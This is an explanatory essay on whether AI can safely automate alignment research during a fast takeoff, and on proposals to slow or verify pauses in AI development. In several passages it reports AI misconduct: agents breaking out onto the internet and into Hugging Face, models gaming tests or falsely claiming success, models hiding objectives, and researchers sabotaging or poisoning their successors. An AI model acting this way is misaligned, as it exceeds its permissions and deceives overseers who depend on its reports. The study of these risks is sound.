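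OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor the model, but it has not said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

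A threshold of this kind would depend on a model's ability rather than the pace of progress, so nobody would have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. Developers could also check it during training, before the model did any research. They would need to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of the training data. Perplexity is only an indirect measure of research ability, since post-training could make a model much better at running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

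## Can AI systems do the safety research a fast takeoff would need?

AI systems can probably do much of the experimental work, but nobody has shown that people could trust them to judge whether the next model is safe. Those judgments are hard to check, and a mistake could affect later models before anyone noticed it. Using AI for safety research also takes computing power and time, which companies racing each other have reasons to use for other things. Defenders of the approach accept most of these objections but think human researchers alone would be too slow.

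If automation made AI progress ten times as fast, a safety team that took six months to study a new model would finish after five years' worth of progress at the old pace. Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next systems safe. Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants the safety loop either to keep up with the capability loop or to help people restrain it.

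### From Superalignment to the current plans

OpenAI turned this idea into a programme in July 2023, when it announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems step by step. It aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

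The team planned to use AI to help people judge answers too difficult for them to judge alone. It also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. To test these methods, it would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the methods detected them.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. But the leading companies still plan to automate safety research. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect to use AI more and more in their safety work.

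OpenAI still wants its automated researcher to work on alignment, and it wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them". Anthropic's models already do some of its safety research, but the company says that if AI built its own successors, people might not manage to build tools that show whether alignment is improving or worsening. Google DeepMind has been less specific, but it thinks AI may have to take on more safety tasks if progress accelerates, so that people can still notice new problems and respond.

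Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) defines the goal more precisely as an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could build the superintelligence should think they could build this too. With such an AI, people would have far more help with the rest of the alignment problem.

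The plan depends on four steps:

1. AI becomes useful for safety research before it is able to overpower people.
2. People can tell whether its safety work is right.
3. Developers give that work enough computing power.
4. People have time to use the results before more dangerous systems arrive.

### Will AI be useful before it is dangerous?

Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for the period in which AI can greatly improve safety but can't yet overpower humanity. We seem to be in that period now, at least for experimental work. Current systems can run long research projects, and nothing suggests that they could overpower humanity.

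But AI systems can already do real damage. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking security tests separately coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. AI has therefore become good at hacking while it is still poor at choosing research problems. If other dangerous skills also arrive early, the useful period could end before AI can do the hardest safety research.

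A fast takeoff would also shorten this period. If AI would take two years to go from useful to dangerous at the present pace, it would take about ten weeks at ten times that pace.

Carlsmith quotes critics of the plan, Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that people have to solve alignment before they can safely rely on AI's help. In early 2024 the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought people were not yet intelligent enough even to attempt the problem and should first find ways to enhance human thinking.

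Carlsmith replies that abandoning AI's help now would mean giving up the most powerful tool available before anyone had seriously tried to use it. He also expects any AI that could take over to be capable of expert alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. That is a good reason to think an AI capable of this research will exist before people lose control, but it doesn't show that people could get honest work out of it or would have much time to use it.

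### Can people check the work?

Capability researchers can often tell whether a change worked by checking whether a score went up. Some alignment research can be tested the same way, but some can be judged only by argument. Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of judging research, which the table illustrates.

| How people judge the work | Example from capability research | Example from alignment research |
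|---|---|---|
| A number improves | A model predicts text more accurately | A model cheats less often |
| Experiments support an explanation | Finding out why a training method works | Finding out what inside a model produced a false explanation |
| People think and argue, with no test available in time | Choosing an overall plan for building advanced AI | Deciding whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe |

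He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, since science has a good record of settling questions by experiment. He is more worried about the third, which resembles philosophy and political debate, where experts often disagree for generations.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the most detailed case against the plan in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that AI could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment without trying to deceive anyone.

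Part of the difficulty is that nobody can measure alignment directly. Developers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to test for honesty, look for warning signs inside the model, or experiment on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results.

A developer also has to combine the evidence from its safety studies. Suppose it thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and runs ten studies, each of which is twice as likely to give a reassuring result if the model is safe than if it is unsafe. If all ten are reassuring and independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But if they all depend on one shared assumption, they may be worth no more than a single study, in which case the chance is still 33%. Using AI systems as researchers makes it more likely that a developer will mistake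 dependent studies for independent ones, because copies of the same model have the same training and the same weaknesses.

People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training rewards a model for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, and it can produce far more research than people have time to read carefully.

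AI models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These rates should be lower on ordinary tasks, and reviewers can still catch many of these errors fairly easily. But a developer that relies on AI for safety research needs it to admit when a model can't be shown to be safe.

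Science usually corrects its errors eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. A company can usually repeat a failed training run, but a developer that released a dangerous system because of a mistaken safety assessment might not get the chance to correct the mistake. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* concludes that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

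Carlsmith proposes starting with the experimental work and using it to improve the methods for checking everything else. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. They could then test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the AI to reach those results, and which ways of working with it are most reliable. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check, to estimate how it would behave on problems they can't check.

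He expects commercial pressure to help as well. Companies that want AI to develop drugs or plan business strategy also need to judge work that has no simple score. If they fail, capability research should slow down too. But the help might come late, because companies could automate AI research first and turn to biology only after most of the takeoff was over.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that good results on practice problems would be enough. A model that learns to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests may learn a lot about those tests but little about honesty. Splitting a difficult judgement into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier, and current methods for combining the answers don't handle correlated evidence well. One of their suggestions is to have AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check closely.

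Their disagreement with Carlsmith is limited. He accepts that judging whether a model is safe depends partly on argument, and they want to develop many of the same methods of checking as he does. The evidence so far supports using AI for experiments while people choose the questions and make the final judgement. People kept those roles in April 2026, when Claude agents outperformed two researchers on a safety problem.

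AI systems could also help by finding evidence of danger. This is easier to check than evidence of safety, because one repeatable case of a model deceiving its developers shows there is a problem, while even many clean tests can't prove there isn't one. Developers could use such evidence to decide when to slow down, even if AI systems never solved alignment.

Leaving the final judgement to people would slow the work. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people can either check everything and become the bottleneck, or stop checking and give AI the power to take over. As a compromise, Carlsmith suggests letting research continue while people review it and step in only when they find a problem. This would save a lot of time, but it would protect people only from mistakes they could recognise soon enough.

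### What if the AI researcher is misaligned?

A misaligned AI could deliberately do bad safety research or withhold its best ideas. Chan and colleagues warn that it could also "poison" the development of its successors. People might be less able to notice these problems, because they would be doing less of the research and losing their expertise.

The risk accumulates because each model would help produce the evidence that the next one is safe. If each assessment had a 95% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that all were right would be 77% for five assessments and 60% for ten. In a fast takeoff, a developer might have to make all ten assessments within a year or two.

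Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems that are capable researchers may not be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of their own. In 2025 he thought existing models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first AI able to automate alignment research might be similar to them. A system that runs short experiments may not need long-term goals or much knowledge of its own situation.

Developments since then are less reassuring. Anthropic has told investors that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading the reasoning they write as they work, but Kahn quotes Pachocki's warning that the company's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". Both developments make it harder to rule out that current models are scheming, though they don't show that this is happening.

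If the AI systems doing safety research were scheming, developers might be able to detect and correct it. Failing that, they could still use the AI under close monitoring for work that people can check thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would use it only until researchers found a way to rule out scheming. It would also require much stricter review than science normally uses. A manager who is good at finding honest mistakes could easily miss sabotage by an employee trying to ruin the company.

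### Will safety research get enough computing power?

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the promised amount, according to about six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike said publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

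The promise was also vague. One source said the team never learned whether it would get equal amounts each year or most of the computing power at the end. Since OpenAI had promised a share of what it had secured by July 2023, the amount would not grow as the company acquired more. If its computing power then grew tenfold, 2% of the new total would be enough to keep the promise.

Competition would probably lead developers to give safety research less computing power during a takeoff, because they could use the same chips to get ahead of their rivals. Outsiders would also have trouble telling how much computing power safety research received, as METR found when Anthropic dropped a planned check.

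Carlsmith considers this one of the most serious problems and says he has no clever solution beyond developers spending the money and effort. He points out that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments, though that advantage would shrink if researchers had to compare different ways of pretraining whole models. Alignment is also a young field, so developers have few experts to consult and few examples of excellent work to train an AI on.

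A developer might have plenty of AI safety researchers even if it gave safety a small share of its chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, so 1% of its chips could run 200,000. It would be harder to give them enough chips for experiments and to keep up with the researchers running on the other 99%. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could support safety research with computing power, tax incentives or prizes.

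### How takeoff speed changes the plan

Some safety work needs slow human deliberation, however quickly AI does the research. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said that solving the alignment problem would include convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that it had done so. Those researchers would need time to examine and debate the evidence. Governments would also have to decide how much risk to accept, and legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish.

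Carlsmith thinks AI could help here too, for example by improving forecasts or finding ways to verify agreements between countries. But he accepts that political decisions depend on people and institutions, so extra AI labour may speed them up less than it speeds up technical research.

In a fast takeoff, developers would have to do more of the safety work in advance, because they would have less time to learn from one generation of AI researchers before relying on the next.

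| Work | If takeoff lasts years | If takeoff lasts months |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for checking AI's research | Researchers can improve them between generations | Researchers need reliable methods before automation |
| Evidence that the first AI researcher is trustworthy | Developers can add to it as they use the system | Developers need strong evidence at the start |
| Experiments on each new model | People and AI can share them | AI has to do most of them |
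| Laws and emergency plans | Governments can revise them as evidence arrives | Governments have to agree on them beforehand |

A summary of Cotra's interview recommends using the time before automation for work that inherently takes a long time. Basic experiments that AI will soon be able to run quickly can wait, if necessary.

A few months of delay would be most useful once AI can greatly speed up safety research but can't yet overpower people. If AI made this research ten times as fast, a three-month delay would allow as much work as two and a half years without AI. If the need for human checking limited the speedup to threefold, the same delay would allow nine months' worth.

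The leading company could delay on its own without losing first place, but only for as long as its lead lasted. In a close race, that might be a few weeks. A longer delay would require an industry-wide slowdown.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith expects the early part of a delay to bring the largest gains, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first. He weighs these gains against the harms that safe superintelligence might prevent if it came sooner. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence could eliminate both, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks delay could easily achieve that for at least the first few years.

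Saving the delay for the critical moment has its own risks. AI would be close to dangerous by then, and Carlsmith concedes that people have good reason to distrust developers who race ahead while promising to slow down at the last second. Developers might also recognise the moment too late. For example, by the time METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out, a three-month delay starting in July would already have ended.

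## Should AI development be slowed, and who would decide?

The case for preparing to slow AI development is strong, because new laws and ways of checking compliance take years to develop, while a fast takeoff might last only months. People disagree much more about whether to slow down now. The answer depends on how likely an intelligence explosion is, whether rivals would slow down too, and how well developers would use the extra time. The companies mostly set their own pace. The heads of several say they want to go slower, but the companies have no binding agreement to do so, and no American or European law limits how quickly AI can take over AI research.

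### Why act early?

Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare before an intelligence explosion begins, because progress during one would be too fast for normal policymaking. Faster progress would also help some threats more than the defences against them. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

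They also worry that courts, voters and foreign governments could not restrain a state or company that could vastly outthink them. A country with a small lead in military research could turn it into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this might attack first.

The drawback of acting early is that governments wouldn't know whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation. But waiting for proof could take up most of the time they have to act. METR's review of Anthropic's July models, for example, came out in November.

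In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers now have dangerous behavior to study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, as METR estimates, returning to its old pace would turn one remaining year into two.

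### What the developers are asking for

Anthropic's June 2026 essay supported having the option of a slowdown or temporary pause. Anthropic said it expected to take part if other developers at or near the frontier did too and everyone could verify it. An agreement would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thought a unilateral pause would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change which company was in front.

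Amodei's essay of 12 September was more urgent. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

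1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

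Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. According to Parekh (2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call the same day, while Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. A slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales, which gives Huang an interest in the outcome but doesn't show that he is wrong.

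In November, Amodei made it plainer that by "pacing" he does not mean halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead asks for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full RSI. In the June essay, he also considered a pause infeasible without better verification. Calling it undesirable goes further, and fits poorly with Anthropic's earlier wish to have the option of pausing.

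OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". "Much longer" could mean months or years, so the statement doesn't commit OpenAI to slowing down at any particular point. Kahn reports that Pachocki also wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

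OpenAI itself has been more cautious. In November 2025 it wrote that studying the risks could help people decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached systems capable of RSI, but it did not say what they should decide. It wanted few new rules for AI about as capable as that year's systems, but doubted that ordinary regulation could cope if superintelligence arrived at unprecedented speed. In that case it expected to work closely with the governments of several countries.

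### Why they keep building

All these companies are still developing stronger models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that Amodei published his September essay while METR was working inside Anthropic and finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

Amodei argues for continuing because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he sees very large benefits. He also believes safe AI is possible, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Nolan reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in February that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic alone to stop training. Pachocki's reasons for continuing are competition and the need for AI that can defend against hostile AI.

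Most of these reasons depend on what other developers do, so a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still go as fast as it can until the others agree. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, but no laboratory paused. A company that publicly supports a slowdown gives up little unless it also accepts a binding rule.

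In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. His plan relies on outside evaluators and eventually on governments, but until legislation passes, Anthropic can decide how much of the plan to follow.

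### What governments could do

Chan and colleagues want governments to learn what is happening inside the companies, develop ways to control the pace of AI development, and prepare for the effects of an intelligence explosion. They do not call for an immediate slowdown.

Most of the data needed for the first of these exist only inside the AI companies. The companies would report how much of their research AI does, how they supervise it, what goes wrong, and how they divide research spending among human researchers, experiments and AI systems that do research. The spending figures would help outsiders estimate the returns to research effort. Governments could also place auditors inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants.

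Governments could control the pace by making further development conditional on good monitoring or by limiting how much a model's abilities may increase in a given period. They could also require companies to run automated research on isolated networks, and work out with data-centre operators how to pause particular research jobs without shutting down everything else. A limit on capability gains would be the hardest to write, because it would need a measure that companies couldn't easily game, and existing indexes of capability are not precise enough for a law to rely on them much.

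Preparation covers emergency plans, defences against engineered diseases, and safe ways for government departments to use AI so they can respond faster. Chan and colleagues also want citizens' groups to have AI good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI, including by the state.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, goes much further in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime with China its "linchpin". In the scenario, American officials see AI heading towards an explosion but conclude that China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone.

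Plan A regulates large clusters of chips more tightly than ideas. Research would be public, so companies would have less reason to race for secret discoveries. Regulators would try to make most progress come from larger training runs, which they can see and count. However, publishing research could also help anyone building AI in secret. Controls on large data centres would fail if someone found a way to produce superhuman AI on a modest number of chips.

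AI development under Plan A would be slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. In the plan's scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. This partly answers the complaint that Plan A gives up growth. Semafor reports that some critics reject the plan's premise that superintelligence would otherwise probably end in disaster.

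Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter treaty that would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. It would guard better against a sudden discovery, but governments would have to police what scientists work on, which is far more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would decide | Does it need China? |
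|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The rate of progress, and full RSI | Companies at first, then governments | Only for the last step |
| Chan and colleagues | Automated research, if the evidence calls for it | Governments | Not to begin |
| Plan A | Progress towards superintelligence until 2040 | A joint regime with China | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and dangerous research | A coalition led by the US and China | Yes |

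### How could anyone verify a pause?

Inspectors would have to know where the important chips are and what they are being used for, and be confident that nobody has a large hidden supply. Anthropic considers this much harder than counting weapons, since a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many ordinary uses. The temptation to cheat would also be enormous, because whoever cheated might gain the lead.

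Even a fairly small hidden supply of chips could matter over time. Suppose a country secretly kept 5% of its chips running. With unchanged software, those chips would need 20 months to do what the full stock could do in one. But if algorithms became 2.5 times more efficient each year, roughly the recent pace for pretraining, the hidden chips would match the full stock's original capability in a little over three years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly in a small secret project, but a long pause would still have to deal with better algorithms as well as chips.

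RSI also makes a slowdown harder to verify. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, a pattern inspectors could look for. An automated researcher mostly reads, reasons and writes code, and its computing activity can look much like that of a model serving customers. A treaty that limited only large training runs could therefore miss much of the work it was meant to slow.

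Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes tools that might help with verification. Taps on network cables would record traffic between machines, power monitors would measure how heavily the machines were used, and "proof of secure erasure" would confirm that a computer's memory held no hidden model. The parties would agree on a short list of facts to check, so inspectors would never need to see a model's weights or customers' data. Intelligence agencies, auditors and whistleblowers would look for anything the devices missed.

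Anthropic points out that countries have verified difficult agreements before, including the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. But building the necessary equipment and trust took decades. Negotiations that started only after a takeoff had begun would probably be too late.

### What the law covers now

Neither the main American state laws nor the European Union's code limits the pace of AI research. They mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks.

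| Rules | When they apply | How far they reach inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and send the state summaries of their assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
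| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025; voluntary | Unclear, because the EU's AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market |

SB 53 addresses internal use most directly. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident. According to the news site The Paypers, New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for companies of this size. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers.

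Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A developer could therefore automate most of its research, use the resulting model only internally, and comply with the law without telling a regulator how much its progress had accelerated.

Federal rules might fill the gap. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a national framework that would build on state laws. The proposal appeared a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). That month Amodei also called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Such a power would apply to an intelligence explosion only if it covered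 AI that a company was not planning to release.

Parekh writes that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. The government can evidently intervene quickly. But taking a model off the market doesn't stop a company from using it for research, and might even free up chips for that research.

### Could the companies legally agree to slow down?

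American antitrust law may prevent the companies from making the kind of agreement that would work best. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but ordinarily condemn agreements to restrict output without considering the reasons. A joint pause, in which rivals promise not to develop or release products, closely resembles an agreement to restrict output.

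Felstead considers a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and its competitors pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement. It is high if the companies sign a contract with one another, and somewhere in between if each contracts separately with the same auditor. The promises and penalties that would make companies keep to a pause are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an agreement.

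Safety might not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main antitrust statute. AI companies could argue that the risks from AI are far greater and fall on people who never bought their products. But the companies would still face years of litigation and possibly damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

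Chatbot subscribers filed the first such case on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had entered an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. If Felstead is right that the law requires an actual agreement, the subscribers will need to show more than that several executives expressed the same opinion.

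Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not have to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

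Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also give the decision to elected officials. He sees no sign that Congress is about to pass such a law.

### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has chosen voluntary oversight over a slowdown. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump and six companies agreed in late September 2026 to an accord covering internal controls, audits and board supervision. The six were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, whose participation suggests that the accord has little to do with slowing development. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Trump also backed more data centres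 and renamed AI "Super Intelligence" at the same time, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

China's government has not publicly committed to a slowdown either, but official language now expresses more concern about AI. In November its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But publishing an essay commits China to much less than accepting foreign inspectors would, and Chinese developers are trying to catch up with their American rivals.

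The United States and China have taken one practical step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay. He also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. That approach might give China a reason to negotiate, or convince it that the real purpose of a slowdown is to preserve an American lead.

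Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei claims more about the danger of a Chinese lead than he shows. A small advantage in models might not bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh these factors.

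### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI development could lead to many deaths that faster progress would have prevented. Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Based on Carlsmith's estimate, a year's delay could still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by even one percentage point. But developers would have to use the year well, because merely postponing the same mistakes would delay cures without reducing the risk.

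Slowing down could also let less careful developers catch up. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one company or country alone, but a weaker one to a verified agreement. It matters less for measures such as reporting, which need not slow anyone much.

Limits on the pace of AI progress could protect the companies already in the lead. A leader that agreed to slow down would keep its customers and its best models, while a newcomer might never be able to overtake it. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest reporting and auditing mainly to companies with the most capable AI researchers, which would spare small firms but leave the problem in place for a company that has just reached the frontier.

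Governments could abuse the same powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Concentrating decisions in one country would also leave most of the world without a say. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems should belong to a body with wider legitimacy, and proposes a role for the United Nations. Such a body would be harder for one government to capture but probably slower to act, which would be a serious drawback if a takeoff lasted only months.

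Some people think there will be no intelligence explosion. If they are right, slowing development now would sacrifice benefits to prevent something that was never going to happen. A limit that applied only once AI was doing nearly all of a company's research would sacrifice much less in that case, because it might never take effect. But there are reasons for caution even without an explosion, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents.

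### Policies that suit a fast or a slow takeoff

Some measures would be useful whether or not AI development is slowed. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* groups its proposals into seven areas, including transparency, government expertise, verification and resilience. In the detailed list, IFP, an American think tank, recommends that a government AI centre and the industry develop verification tools together, offer prizes for them and help build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

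| Measure | If takeoff is slow | If takeoff is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on AI's share of research | Better forecasts and ordinary oversight | Early warning |
| Verification tools | Time to test them and build trust | A pause becomes possible at short notice |
| Defences against cyberattacks and disease | Protection from today's threats | Protection that is ready in time |
| Government technical staff | Better regulation | Officials who can understand the evidence quickly |

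The same list includes extending America's lead over China, to gain time to manage the risks and more influence over Beijing. This is harder to call low-regret. A longer lead would help if the United States used it to slow down safely, but pursuing one could speed up the race and make it harder to reach the agreement that verification is meant to support.
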